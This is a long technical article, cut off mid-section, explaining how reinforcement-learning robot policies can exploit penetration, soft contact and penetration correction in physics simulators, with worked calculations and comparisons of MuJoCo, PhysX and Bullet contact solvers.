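# How learned robot policies exploit penetration and soft contact in physics simulators

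## Contact in a physics simulator, and what it means to exploit it

A physics simulator for robotics predicts how a robot and the objects around it move under gravity, motor torques and contact. Roboticists use simulators to design machines, to test controllers before running them on hardware and, increasingly, to train the controllers themselves. Most simulated bodies represent hard objects, such as metal links, plastic shells and floors, which should touch without overlapping. In practice they do overlap, usually slightly, and the simulator then pushes them apart. This overlap is called penetration, and penetration depth is how far one body reaches into the other. A controller that learns by trial and error in the simulator may perform better there by exploiting penetration, and come to depend on motions that no real robot can perform.

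### Learning inside a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the robot senses to motor commands. An engineer writes a reward, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, for instance by how closely it keeps to a target speed, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), proximal policy optimization has become the de facto standard algorithm for policies meant for real robots. Training takes days or years of simulated time, which comes to billions of calls to the simulator (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, *Contact Models in Robotics*, 2023). Graphics processors make this practical by running many copies of the robot at once. The learning algorithm takes in a batch of observations, one from each copy, and returns a batch of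 actions (*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, 2026). In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025), 4,096 copies of a soccer robot learn to jump at the same time. If the finished policy runs on the real robot without further training, roboticists call this zero-shot transfer. Tang, Lin and colleagues achieved it in *IndustReal* (2023) with a robot arm that picks up, places and inserts pegs, gears and connectors, at success rates of 83 to 99% over 600 real trials.

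The learning algorithm uses only the reward to improve the policy, so it reinforces a trick that raises the reward through a numerical artefact just as it reinforces skill. Training with thousands of simulated copies over billions of steps provides many chances to find such a trick.

### One simulation step

A simulator advances time in short steps of length Δt, and within each step it does three things in order.

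Contact simulation begins with collision detection, which looks for bodies that overlap, touch or nearly touch. For each pair it returns the points where the two surfaces meet, the direction perpendicular to the contact (the normal) and the gap *d*, a signed distance that is positive when the bodies are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. A model with *n* shapes has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 435 for thirty shapes. Checking every pair in detail would take too long, so simulators first discard most of them with quick tests, such as whether the spheres enclosing two shapes intersect. Users can also set a collision filter, which makes the simulator ignore contact between chosen pairs of bodies, so that those pairs generate no contact force however deeply they overlap.

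Next, the contact solver computes the forces. It has to compute them together because the robot's body couples the contacts, so extra load on one foot changes the load on the others.

The last stage is integration, which turns forces into motion. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that most simulators compute the new velocity as the old velocity plus acceleration times Δt, and the new position as the old position plus the *new* velocity times Δt. The bodies jump to their new positions, and the simulator does not check for collisions again until the next step.

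### The law of rigid contact

For ideally rigid bodies, three conditions tie the gap *d* to the normal force *f*, the force that pushes the bodies apart:

*d* ≥ 0,  *f* ≥ 0,  *d* · *f* = 0.

The gap between two bodies is never negative, so they do not overlap. The normal force is never negative, so a floor can push on a foot but cannot pull on it. The product of the gap and the force is always zero, so bodies exert a contact force on each other only when they touch. Together, these rules are called the Signorini condition. Coulomb's law adds a friction force along the surface, which can be at most μ times the normal force, where μ is the friction coefficient of the two materials. Below that limit the contact can stick. Once it slides, the friction force equals the limit and opposes the sliding.

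At *d* = 0, these conditions allow any contact force from zero upwards, so the force depends on the robot's motion and the other forces acting on it, not on the gap alone. When a robot stands still on level ground, the floor pushes up with a force equal to the robot's weight. When the robot pushes off, the floor pushes harder, always just enough to keep the feet from sinking. Such a floor does not compress and spring back. The conditions forbid *d* < 0, so they define no force for bodies that already overlap, and a simulator's developers have to choose one.

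Simulators differ in how strictly they prevent penetration. A hard contact model allows none and solves for the force needed to prevent it. In the discrete form that Beker and colleagues give, the gap predicted for the end of the step must be at least zero, and a force may act only where that predicted gap is exactly zero. A compliant contact model lets bodies that are pressed together rest while overlapping. The oldest kind, penalty contact, computes the force from penetration depth and speed, like a spring with a damper.

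### Why simulators let bodies overlap

Time steps are one reason, and they affect hard contact too. The soccer simulation above runs at 120 steps per second. A foot moving down at 1 metre per second travels about 8 millimetres per step, so it can be just above the floor at one check and well inside it at the next. Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation* that most simulators detect contacts only at the start of a step. These simulators therefore allow some penetration between checks. Looking ahead helps only in part, because the solver predicts the end of the step from the geometry at its start. Event-driven simulators instead find the exact moment of each impact, which makes them more accurate, but they need so much computation that they remain rare in robotics. A simulator could instead move the bodies back to the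 surface after every step, but this requires repeated collision detection, which Le Lidec and colleagues also judge too computationally demanding for robotics.

Once two bodies overlap, the simulator has to separate them. Removing an 8-millimetre overlap in a single step of 1/120 second would require them to separate at about 1 metre per second. Beker and colleagues warn that such corrections introduce large velocities and make the simulation jitter. Simulators therefore apply a gentler penetration correction, an extra force or velocity that works over several steps, during which the bodies still overlap.

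Simulators also use soft contact because the exact problem is hard to solve. The *Computation* chapter of the documentation for MuJoCo, a simulator widely used for robot learning, notes that the standard formulation of rigid contact with friction is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, though the chapter adds that this concerns the worst case and that a quick solution may be possible in practice. The exact problem also doesn't always have a single answer. When a box rests on its four corners, many ways of sharing the weight among them produce the same motion, and a rigid model provides no basis for choosing one. Compliance removes the ambiguity, because if each corner sinks in proportion to the load it carries, only one distribution of the load fits. But according to Beker and colleagues, every contact then penetrates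 in proportion to the force it transmits.

Speed and stability are both reasons to approximate contact. A single pair of intricate parts can have 1,000 to 10,000 contacts, according to Tang and colleagues. Vuong and Pham (2023), in *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly*, observe that so many contact points slow the simulation and may make it numerically unstable. Penalty contact is simple to compute, but according to the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), it produces large, unrealistic penetrations by default. A stiffer spring reduces them but requires a smaller time step, which slows the simulation. Halving the step doubles the number of steps in every simulated second, so someone who has to run billions of steps has good reason to accept softer contact.

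MuJoCo's developers argue that a compliant contact model can be closer to reality than a rigid one, because all real materials deform and designers often make the parts of a robot that touch the world soft on purpose. Le Lidec and colleagues object that the amount of compliance in MuJoCo has no physical justification and serves only to make the contact problem easier to solve. The two positions are compatible. Real contacts do give, but a simulated contact may give far more than the material it represents, and a policy trained in the simulator learns from whatever excess there is.

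### When penetration becomes an exploit

A penetration exploit is behaviour that earns reward because of penetration or ignored contact, and would lose that reward if the bodies were solid. One can test for it by making the bodies solid, changing nothing else, and checking whether the behaviour still earns the reward. A behaviour can be an exploit even if the robot could do the task without it. For example, a robot that bounds across a springy floor might, with different training, learn to walk across a solid one and score as well, but the bounding would still be an exploit. Tang and colleagues warn that spurious overlaps are unavoidable in simulations with much contact, especially at real-time speed, and that an agent can exploit the inaccurate collisions for reward and learn a policy that is unlikely to work on a real robot.

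One way to carry out the test is to replay a trained policy in a simulator with hard contact. Schwarke and colleagues did this with a four-legged robot's policy trained with penalty contact, and the robot fell after a few time steps. The fall alone proves little, because a policy may fail in any simulator that differs from the one it was trained in. But policies trained with a smoothed version of hard contact still worked when the team replayed them, so the change of simulator was not enough by itself to make a robot fall.

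Another way is to measure the overlap directly. For their peg-insertion task, Tang and colleagues sampled 1,000 points on and inside the peg, computed how far the deepest point reached into the socket walls, and counted successes only in episodes where that depth stayed below a limit. They repeated the count with limits from 0.5 to 2 millimetres, on parts with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres. Because this method measures the shapes themselves, it detects an overlap whether or not the contact solver responded to it. It cannot show that the reward depended on the overlap, and a replay is better evidence of that.

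Penetration is often harmless. A simulated robot may stand with its feet a fraction of a millimetre deep in the floor; if the floor became solid, the feet would rise by that fraction and the robot would stand as before. Even fairly soft contact can be harmless. Schwarke and colleagues smooth contact by scaling the contact force by a factor that fades gradually with distance instead of dropping to zero where the surfaces separate. At the setting they used for their main comparison, the factor is still about 0.27 when a foot is a centimetre above the ground. Policies trained this way still worked under hard contact, and *DiffSim2Real* (2024) transferred policies trained with the same kind of smoothing to a real four-legged robot. Softness is a problem when the reward depends on it, and the amount of softness alone doesn't determine whether it does.

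Simulating soft ground on purpose is a separate case. If an engineer models a foam mat because the robot will run on one, the floor should compress, and the right comparison is the real mat, not a solid floor. A gait that bounces on the simulated foam is legitimate as long as the real foam returns as much of the energy. The contact model therefore needs enough adjustable parameters to match a particular material, a requirement that MuJoCo's developers set for soft models in general.

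Policies can exploit simulated contact in three ways. First, penetration may return force or energy. For example, a four-legged robot presses its feet into a floor that acts as a spring, and the floor throws it into trampoline-like jumps. Second, penetration may let bodies pass through each other or lock together, as when a gripper sinks its fingertips into an object and lifts it from the inside. Third, the simulator may never compute the contact at all. If self-collision (contact between two parts of the same robot) is switched off, one leg can swing through the other. Engineers often disable contacts on purpose to save time. *ConCent* (2026), a method for learning manipulation from a single demonstration, speeds up training by pruning collisions it classes as non-essential. To keep the policy from exploiting the missing collisions, the method subtracts reward according to the distance between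 the bodies involved and ends the episode if they penetrate severely.

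## How penetration produces force and energy

Penalty contact shows most plainly what a policy can gain from overlap, because its whole law fits on one line. Let δ be the penetration depth, which is the gap *d* with its sign reversed, and let *v* be the speed at which the two surfaces approach each other. In the version that Schwarke and colleagues use, overlapping bodies push each other apart with a normal force

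*f* = *k*δ + *c* · max(*v*, 0).

The stiffness *k* sets how much force each millimetre of penetration depth produces, as in a spring. The damping coefficient *c* adds force while the bodies approach, which removes energy from the impact. Once they start to separate, the damping term is zero and only the spring force remains.

### The floor as a spring

Compressing a contact spring of stiffness k to depth δ stores ½*k*δ² of energy. Damping that acts only during approach dissipates some energy as the contact compresses but none as it rebounds, so the spring returns all the energy it stored.

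Suppose a 50 kg robot stands on four feet, each with a contact stiffness of 12,000 N/m, the value in Schwarke and colleagues' experiment with a simulated quadruped. Each foot carries about 123 N and so rests about 10 mm below the surface. If the feet sink to 30 mm, each contact stores 5.4 J, for a total of about 22 J. Raising the robot by 1 cm takes about 4.9 J, so the floor can lift it about 4.4 cm from its lowest point. This brings the feet 3 cm up to the surface and then 1.4 cm into the air.

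A robot that drops with stiff legs from only 1.4 cm above the floor sinks 30 mm into it and, without damping, rises to 1.4 cm again. If the floor were rigid and absorbed the landing, the motors would have to supply about 7 J for each hop. A damping coefficient of 3 N·s/m, also from that experiment, removes less than 0.25 J on the way down and nothing on the way up. To settle without oscillating, the robot would need about 775 N·s/m at each foot, acting on the way down and on the way up.

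The bounce is also slow enough for a walking robot's policy to exploit. Its half-period is about 0.1 seconds, given by π√(*m*/4*k*), where *m* is the robot's mass. A policy that sends 50 commands per second can send five in that time, enough to push with the legs at the right moment and build up height.

An undamped spring returns nearly all the energy of an impact, but real hard surfaces can return far less. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2022), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, used 550 recorded tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The coefficient of restitution (the ratio of rebound speed to impact speed) that best fitted the tosses was 0.125, which leaves less than 2% of the energy. This result is for one pair of materials, and a rubber foot would bounce more.

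Other penalty laws do damp the rebound. The simplest applies the same damping in both directions, but the damping term can exceed the spring term when a foot leaves quickly, and the floor then pulls on the foot. *Contact and Friction Simulation for Computer Graphics* (Andrews, Erleben and Ferguson, 2022) describes a law that multiplies the spring force by a factor between 0 and 1 whenever the bodies move apart, so the spring returns only that fraction of its energy. Drake, one of the simulators that Acosta and colleagues tested, uses *f* = *k*δ(1 + *bv*) and sets any negative result to zero. With their fitted *b* of 0.4 s/m, the force at a given depth is 20% higher when the surfaces approach at 0.5 m/s and 20% lower when they separate at that speed.

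The number of contact points also affects the force. Vuong and Pham show that if every point has its own spring of stiffness *K*, then *N* points together can have any stiffness from zero to *NK* along a given direction, depending on their normals. In one of their examples, a slight change in a cylinder's pose raises the number of points from one to three. They also simulated a box sliding down a plane made of many small pieces, with up to 512 contact points. The real box slid to the bottom, but the simulated one stuck, which they attribute to excessive contact force and the resulting friction. When they capped the total stiffness, the simulated box closely followed the path that theory predicts.

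The simulator can also create energy when the number of contact springs changes. If three springs replace one at the same depth, the stored energy triples although nothing has done any work. A policy could gain this extra energy by turning an object into the pose with more springs just before letting go.

### Overlap between time steps

A body has to do work to compress a real spring, but in a simulator it can penetrate a surface without doing that work. At 1 m/s and a time step of 5 ms, a foot can be 5 mm deep before the simulator detects the contact. The contact spring then pushes as if the foot had compressed it by 5 mm, although nothing resisted the foot on the way in. For the robot above, this adds as much as 0.6 J to a landing with 25 J of kinetic energy.

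A stiffer floor increases the gain. At a hundred times the stiffness, the same 5 mm of penetration would store 60 J, more than the energy of the landing. Ignoring gravity and damping, the four contacts push with 24,000 N for the whole 5 ms step, which changes the robot's speed by 2.4 m/s. A robot that came down at 1 m/s therefore leaves at 1.4 m/s. If the simulator first detects contact at a depth of 2.5 mm instead, the robot leaves at 0.92 m/s. Whether the robot gains or loses energy depends on how deep its feet are when the simulator detects contact.

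Su et al. (2009), in *Energy Stability and Fracture for Frame Rate Rigid Body Simulations*, show how visible such errors can become. They simulated dropping a pillar that breaks into pieces on impact. The pieces behaved as expected with a small time step, but some bounced unphysically high with a step of one animation frame. Enforcing energy conservation made them behave normally again at the same long step.

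Overlap also builds up when the contact solver stops before finding an exact solution. *DeVI* (2026), a method that teaches simulated humanoids to handle objects, notes that common simulators limit the solver to a fixed number of iterations, which leaves some penetration. The penetration is worst in hands, where the solver must resolve many finger contacts in the same step.

### Why stiffer springs need smaller steps

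The obvious remedy for a springy floor is a stiffer spring, but the time step limits how stiff it can be. Consider a mass *m* on an undamped spring, in a simulator with the usual update, velocity first and then position. Each step multiplies position and velocity by the same matrix, and the motion stays bounded only if

Δ*t* < 2√(*m*/*k*).

If the time step exceeds that limit, each oscillation is larger than the last and the simulation diverges. Making the contact a hundred times stiffer requires a time step ten times shorter. A simulation within the limit can still get the energy wrong. The robot that left the floor at 1.4 m/s had a limit of about 6.5 ms, and its time step was within that.

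The lightest moving part usually limits the time step, while the whole robot's weight determines how deep the feet sink. If only 0.2 kg of the leg moves freely when the foot strikes the floor, a stiffness of 12,000 N/m requires a time step below about 8 ms. The same limit means that the shallowest resting depth for a given time step is the load on the foot times Δ*t*²/4*m*, where *m* is the freely moving mass. With 123 N on each foot, that is 3.8 mm at a 5 ms time step and 0.15 mm at 1 ms. Shorter time steps reduce the depth quickly but slow the simulation. Acosta and colleagues observe that roboticists often choose stiffness and similar parameters to maximise speed, and may be only peripherally aware of how much this reduces realism.

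*Asynchronous Variational Contact Mechanics* (2010) stacks ever stiffer springs between two surfaces, so that no finite speed can compress them all. The stiffness of the *l*-th spring grows as *l*³, so the time step it needs shrinks as 1/*l*^(3/2), consistent with the square root in the limit above. To make this workable, the method gives each spring its own time step, but according to Andrews and colleagues, long running times have limited its use.

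A solver can avoid the limit by computing the force from the state at the end of the step instead of the start, but this makes the problem harder to solve. *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact* (2021) sets the stiffness so that the contact's natural period equals the time step, which is too stiff for the simple update above. A mass resting under its own weight then sinks only 0.25 micrometres at a 1 ms step and 25 micrometres at 10 ms. Simulating in steps therefore does not have to produce deep resting contact.

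### Speed from penetration correction

Simulators that solve for contact forces directly, without a penalty spring, still need penetration correction. A common form, Baumgarte stabilisation, removes a fraction β of the depth in each step. To do so, the simulator requires the bodies to separate at a speed of at least

βδ/Δ*t*.

With an overlap of 5 mm and a 5 ms step, β = 0.2 requires an upward speed of 0.2 m/s and β = 1 requires 1 m/s. With β = 1, the robot reaches the surface at the end of the step, still moving up at 1 m/s, and hops about 5 cm. With β = 0.2, it still has 4 mm to rise after the step, and gravity slows it by about 0.05 m/s each step. The robot slows as fast as the required speed falls, so it settles at the surface without hopping.

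A small β does not prevent a launch when the overlap is deeper. At 20 mm of overlap, β = 0.2 requires a separation speed of 0.8 m/s. Gravity removes only part of that speed before the overlap closes, so the robot leaves the floor at about 0.55 m/s and hops about 1.5 cm. A policy can get a faster launch by forcing a foot or finger deeper, for example by pressing it in with a strong motor.

The corrective speed becomes real momentum when the simulator stores it in the body's velocity and the contact opens before anything removes it. The Bullet physics forum thread *Anti-penetration (stabilization for ineq joints)* describes this problem in one programmer's simulation code. A hinge can pull as well as push, so a later correction can cancel an earlier one. But a contact can only push and becomes inactive once the bodies separate, so the body keeps the speed.

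Shortening the step does not remove the effect. In one step, a falling body can sink by at most its speed times Δ*t*. The correction divides that depth by Δ*t*, so at any step size it can add a rebound of up to β times the landing speed, which acts like extra restitution. *Kinetix* (2024), a set of simulated physics tasks for reinforcement learning, uses a similar correction, which according to its documentation introduces some "bounce" and can make collisions slightly more elastic.

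Penetration correction is closely related to penalty contact. Andrews and colleagues derive the correction from a spring and damper that the solver evaluates at the end of the step, which gives β = *k*Δ*t*/(*k*Δ*t* + *c*). With a stiffness of 12,000 N/m and a 5 ms step, β is 0.2 for a damping coefficient of 240 N·s/m and 0.95 for 3 N·s/m. *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* (2025) also compares the correction to a linear spring and warns that it can cause excessive oscillation. Some engines therefore cap the speed at which the correction pushes bodies apart.

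In the forum thread, Erin Catto, the developer of the Box2D physics engine, recommends leaving small overlaps uncorrected, which stops resting bodies from jittering. Catto also recommends computing the correction as a separate pseudo-velocity, which moves the bodies apart but does not carry over into the next step. *Uncertainty Quantification Study of a Re-entry Breakup* (Williamson, Jilete and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of colliding spacecraft debris that offers both ordinary and separate correction. The paper notes that ordinary correction adds unphysical energy and that users often choose a β of about 0.2 for stability. With separate correction, the simulator ran robustly at about 0.6. Separate correction still raises the body by a few millimetres, but it adds no speed.

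### Passing through and locking in

To separate two bodies, a simulator needs a direction as well as a force, and it usually chooses the shortest way out. In an example from Andrews and colleagues, once a ball's centre is inside a box, the algorithm finds the nearest face and pushes the ball out through it. This works while the ball is still close to the face where it entered. After the ball passes the middle, the nearest face is on the far side, so the contact force that had resisted the ball now pushes it through the box. *S4R* (2026), which presents a method for separating overlapping objects in computer-generated scenes, calls this medial-axis ambiguity. The medial axis is the set of points inside a shape that are equally close to two or more parts of its surface.

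With soft contact, it takes little force to push a fingertip to the middle of a thin plate. If the fingertip is modeled as a point and the plate is 10 mm thick, again with a contact stiffness of 12,000 N/m, the resistance peaks at 60 N at a depth of 5 mm. A stronger push sends the fingertip through, and it then needs another 60 N to come back, so the plate can hold it on the far side.

The fingertip can also penetrate the plate by moving fast instead of pressing hard. At 1 m/s and a 5 ms step, it can reach the middle of the plate between two checks, and above 2 m/s it can cross the whole plate without the simulator detecting a contact, which is called tunnelling. Extra stiffness only raises the speed required because, as Andrews and colleagues point out, bodies moving fast enough will pass through each other however stiff the penalty spring is. Williamson and colleagues therefore limit the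 time step so that the fastest object cannot travel further than the size of the smallest one, and they search within the step for the moment of impact.

Thin and concave shapes cause further problems because the simulator computes each contact normal from nearby geometry alone. As a body moves, the nearest surface can change between steps, which abruptly changes the direction of the force. When a concave part consists of many convex pieces, each piece generates its own contacts, and neighbouring pieces may push in different directions. Some collision tests check only the corner points of one body's mesh against the other body, so a thin feature can pass between those points without producing a contact.

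Contact normals that point in opposite directions can also lock bodies together. Suppose a peg overlaps two opposite walls of a socket by 2 mm each, at the same stiffness. A solid peg that wide could not enter the socket, but in the simulator each wall pushes on the peg with 24 N. These forces cancel, but their friction limits add up. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the walls can hold the peg against a pull of 24 N, the weight of about 2.4 kg, without any motor squeezing it.

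### Why training finds these effects

Rewards usually measure speed or success and do not penalize penetration depth. Schwarke and colleagues' reward is based on the robot's forward speed, body height and upright posture, with small penalties for the size of its commands and the speed of its joints. None of these terms depends on how far the feet sink into the floor. The policy therefore loses no reward by taking energy from the floor, whereas getting the same energy from the legs may require larger commands or faster joints.

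Work on robot hands has a similar gap. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers who address penetration do so only in the reference motions a policy learns to imitate, not in the motions the trained policy produces. Omnigrasp, a grasping method in the survey, reports a 94.6% success rate and explicitly omits any measure of penetration.

Policies also exploit simulator errors unrelated to contact. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, the simulator calculates thrust from tail speed, so it can assign the same thrust to a large, slow stroke and a small, fast flutter. An unconstrained policy settled on the flutter, a motion for which the researchers had never checked the water model. They call anything a model cannot penalise "free reward", but say their experiments do not prove this for other robots. *Auditing a Learned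 Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a similar failure in neural-network simulators trained on recordings of walking that contained no falls. Some of these simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the policies trained in them fell in all 80 episodes of a test with real physics equations.

A springy floor is especially easy to learn to exploit because the benefit grows gradually. A policy that lands slightly harder rises slightly higher, and if this improves its score, training reinforces the harder landing. Passing through an object has no such gradual benefit, since a push that stops just short of the object's middle gains nothing. But training varies the commands at random, and a single simulated robot that gets through and earns the reward is enough for training to start reinforcing the behavior.

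## Contact solvers in MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet

What a policy can gain from penetration depends on the contact solver. MuJoCo uses compliant contact and solves its equations almost exactly, so its penetration comes mainly from settings the user can inspect. PhysX and Bullet normally treat contact as hard, but they stop the solver before it converges and then push apart any bodies that still overlap.

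Le Lidec and colleagues sort simulators by which laws of rigid contact they keep. Two of the laws are the Signorini condition and Coulomb's law. The third, the maximum dissipation principle, states that friction at a sliding contact removes as much energy as Coulomb's limit allows. All three together form a nonlinear complementarity problem, which is hard to solve, so most simulators give something up:

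- A linear complementarity problem keeps the Signorini condition but replaces the round limit on friction with a four-sided one, so friction depends on direction.
- A cone complementarity problem keeps both friction laws but relaxes the Signorini condition while a contact slides.
- RaiSim, a simulator for legged robots, keeps the Signorini condition and Coulomb's law but not maximum dissipation.

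Le Lidec and colleagues place Bullet and PhysX in the first group, and MuJoCo in the second together with Drake.

| | MuJoCo | PhysX | Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Compliant | Hard by default | Hard by default |
| Solver | Newton's method, run to convergence | Gauss-Seidel, fixed number of sweeps | Gauss-Seidel, up to an iteration limit |
| Main settings for penetration | Time constant, damping ratio, impedance | Iterations, rest offset, cap on correction speed | Iterations, error reduction, constraint softening |
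| What a policy can use | Sinking under motor force, lift while sliding | Leftover overlap and the speed that removes it | Leftover overlap and the speed that removes it |

### MuJoCo

At each step, MuJoCo computes an acceleration for the whole robot that stays as close as possible to the acceleration it would have without contact, while also bringing each contact close to a reference acceleration. The reference acceleration pushes overlapping surfaces apart like a damped spring. The best balance between the two is the solution to a convex problem, so there is only one. MuJoCo's *Modeling* chapter reports that the default solver, Newton's method, usually needs around 5 iterations to find it and rarely more than 20.

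The balance between the two aims depends on a number *d* between 0 and 1, the impedance. Let δ be the penetration depth, *v* the speed at which the surfaces approach and *a*₀ the acceleration at which they would approach if the contact vanished. For a single contact, the actual acceleration into the surface is approximately

*a* = (1 − *d*) · *a*₀ − *d* · (*bv* + *k*δ).

With *d* = 0.95, the contact leaves 5% of the acceleration that gravity and the motors would produce. The spring and damper have to counteract this remainder, and the spring can do so only when the bodies overlap. A perfectly hard contact would need *d* = 1, but MuJoCo restricts *d* to the range from 0.0001 to 0.9999.

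Users set these quantities through two parameters. The first, `solref`, normally contains a time constant *T* and a damping ratio ζ, with defaults of 0.02 seconds and 1. The second, `solimp`, describes how the impedance changes with depth. By default *d* is 0.9 at the surface and rises along a smooth curve to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm, where it stays. If *d*ᵥᵥ stands for that final value, MuJoCo computes the damping and stiffness as

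*b* = 2 / (*d*ᵥᵥ*T*),  *k* = *d* / (*d*ᵥᵥ²*T*²ζ²).

The resting depth follows in two lines. At rest both *a* and *v* are zero, so *dk*δ = (1 − *d*)*a*₀. If the impedance is constant, *d* equals *d*ᵥᵥ and *dk* is simply 1/(*T*²ζ²), which gives

δ = *a*₀ · (1 − *d*) · *T*² · ζ².

In this formula, from MuJoCo's documentation, *a*₀ is the gravitational acceleration *g* for an object lying on the floor under its own weight, and mass does not appear. A 1 kg box and a 100 kg box therefore sink equally far, whereas on a penalty spring the heavier one would sink a hundred times as far. This is because MuJoCo scales the softness of a contact by the inverse of the body's inertia, so a heavier body gets a stiffer contact.

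With the default time constant, *gT*² is 3.9 mm. A constant impedance of 0.9 would give a depth of 0.39 mm, and one of 0.95 would give 0.20 mm. The default impedance curve, which runs between these two values, gives 0.37 mm. At a fixed impedance, depth grows with the square of the time constant. At *T* = 0.4 seconds, *gT*² is 1.57 m, and even with an impedance of 0.95 the box rests 7.8 cm below the surface.

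These depths are for one frictionless contact. If a box rests on four corners, each carries a quarter of the weight and the depth is about a quarter as large at the same impedance. So the depth depends on how many contact points the collision detector returns, but not on the mass.

MuJoCo's documentation describes the resting depth under a constant external load as independent of the effective mass. By the formula above, this is true for loads that grow in proportion to the mass, as gravity does, but not for motor force. Suppose a fingertip with an effective mass of 0.1 kg pushes sideways against a fixed wall with 20 N. Without the wall it would accelerate at 200 m/s², about twenty times *g*, and at the default settings it comes to rest 4 mm inside the wall. Doubling the force doubles the depth. A policy can therefore control penetration depth through its motor commands, and light parts such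 as fingertips and feet go deepest for a given force.

Some of the softness in a MuJoCo model may be unintended. By default, the engine automatically raises any contact time constant shorter than twice the time step. At a 20 ms step, the standard 0.02 seconds becomes 0.04, and the box above sinks about 0.8 mm instead of 0.37 mm. MuJoCo also averages the contact settings of two touching shapes if neither has priority, with equal weights unless the user changes them. A floor with a time constant of 0.02 seconds and a foot with one of 0.4 seconds give a contact time constant of 0.21 seconds. With that value, the box would sink 2.2 cm, even though the floor has the standard setting.

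The damping ratio determines whether the floor springs back. At the default of 1, the contact is critically damped, so the spring and damper separate the surfaces without overshooting. Lower values make the contact bouncy. Users can also enter stiffness and damping directly, as negative numbers, and a damping of zero then gives a perfectly elastic collision. A bouncy setting can be a reasonable choice. When Acosta and colleagues fitted MuJoCo to their recorded cube tosses, the best match had a stiffness of 3,300 and a damping of 45 in these units, well below the critical damping of about 115.

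#### Lift from sliding

A policy could also exploit MuJoCo's relaxed friction, even if resting contacts did not sink. Under the exact laws, surfaces that slide while pressed together don't separate. In the cone complementarity problem, however, a contact that carries force and slides at speed *v*ₜ must also separate at speed μ*v*ₜ, where μ is the friction coefficient.

If the normal force is *f*, friction removes power μ*fv*ₜ from the sliding motion. The normal force adds the same power by pushing the body up at speed μ*v*ₜ, so energy that should have become heat lifts the body instead. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, the body can then interact with the floor across a gap of Δ*t* · μ*v*ₜ. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a sliding speed of 1 m/s and a 5 ms step, the gap is 2.5 mm.

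Le Lidec and colleagues tested this in their own implementation of the contact models, not in MuJoCo. A cube with an initial sideways velocity bounced as it slid, and its energy clearly differed from the analytical solution. Only a solver for the full nonlinear problem followed that solution closely. In another test, they pulled a 1 kg cube along a plane with a force that rose from 0 to 20 N over one second. The cube slid above the plane at a height proportional to the time step. With their friction coefficient of 0.4, an ideal cube would reach about 6.5 m/s by the end. At a 1 ms step, that speed corresponds to a gap of 2.6 mm. They chose these high speeds to make the effect visible, and a slowly slipping foot would rise much less.

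In MuJoCo the outcome also depends on the margin, which is the largest gap at which the engine can generate contact force. A sliding body can glide above the floor if the margin is positive. If it is zero, the force stops as soon as the surfaces part, and the body drops back and may hop. In both cases, a policy that drags a foot gets a small upward push that a rigid floor would not provide.

MuJoCo's developers call these effects numerically small but undesirable for hard contact. They defend them for soft contact because an object pushed sideways on a soft surface should rise slightly as it starts to move. Le Lidec and colleagues say it is still debated whether the artefact rules the model out for robotics. For learning, the size of the lift matters less than whether the reward increases with it, which could happen if the policy is rewarded for low joint effort or high forward speed.

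The same relaxation softens friction, so a contact that should stick can slip slowly under load. MuJoCo has an optional pass that solves friction again without softening, but its documentation calls this an ad hoc correction that can occasionally make complex contacts unstable.

#### Energy from the integrator

Accurate contact forces do not guarantee accurate energy, because the integrator can introduce errors when it converts those forces into motion. In May 2026, MuJoCo 3.8.1 restricted an option called midpoint integration. According to the release notes, the option holds external forces constant over each time step, which causes energy gain during contact. A later version replaced the option.

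In September 2026 MuJoCo added an optional integrator, `discrete`, which solves for contact forces and the next velocity together. Contacts under it are stable at any stiffness and any time step, but according to MuJoCo's documentation, a contact too stiff for the time step would still rebound on impact. By default, the engine replaces such a contact with the stiffest spring that doesn't rebound. This adds damping, which grows with the time step. The integrator is still under development, and policies trained with the older integrators don't benefit from it.

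### PhysX

PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, runs underneath Isaac Gym and is the original engine of its successor, Isaac Lab. Both are frameworks for robot learning on graphics processors. The PhysX solver handles contacts one at a time, computing the force that would prevent penetration at each one from its current estimates for all the others. Correcting one contact disturbs its neighbours, so an accurate answer takes many passes through the contacts, called sweeps, but PhysX stops after a number of sweeps that the user sets.

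In the plain version of this method, every sweep works on the whole time step. Temporal Gauss-Seidel, which robot-learning frameworks normally use, divides the step into as many substeps as there are position iterations. It makes one sweep per substep and then moves the bodies, so the next sweep works with up-to-date overlaps. The contact points and normals still come from the collision check at the start of the full step. The solver then adjusts the velocities once more in the velocity iterations.

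`legged_gym`, a widely used package for training walking robots in Isaac Gym, defaults to a 5 ms time step, four position iterations and no velocity iterations. Each substep therefore lasts 1.25 ms, and every contact gets four sweeps, however many other contacts it is coupled to.

PhysX uses two distances, the contact offset and the rest offset, to control contact. It generates a contact once the gap between two shapes is smaller than the sum of their contact offsets. With `legged_gym`'s offset of 1 cm per shape, this happens when a foot is still 2 cm above the floor, so the solver can slow the foot before it penetrates the surface. At a 5 ms step, a foot would have to move faster than 4 m/s to cross those 2 cm between two contact checks. The rest offset sets where the surfaces should settle. At zero they should just touch, at a positive value a gap should remain, and at a negative value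 the surfaces are intended to overlap.

When bodies overlap, PhysX pushes them apart at no more than a set speed, the maximum depenetration velocity. `legged_gym` sets this limit to 1 m/s in Isaac Gym. Isaac Lab sets it per robot, and its supplied configurations use 1 m/s for the ANYmal quadrupeds, 5 m/s for the Franka arm and 1,000 m/s for the five-fingered Shadow Hand.

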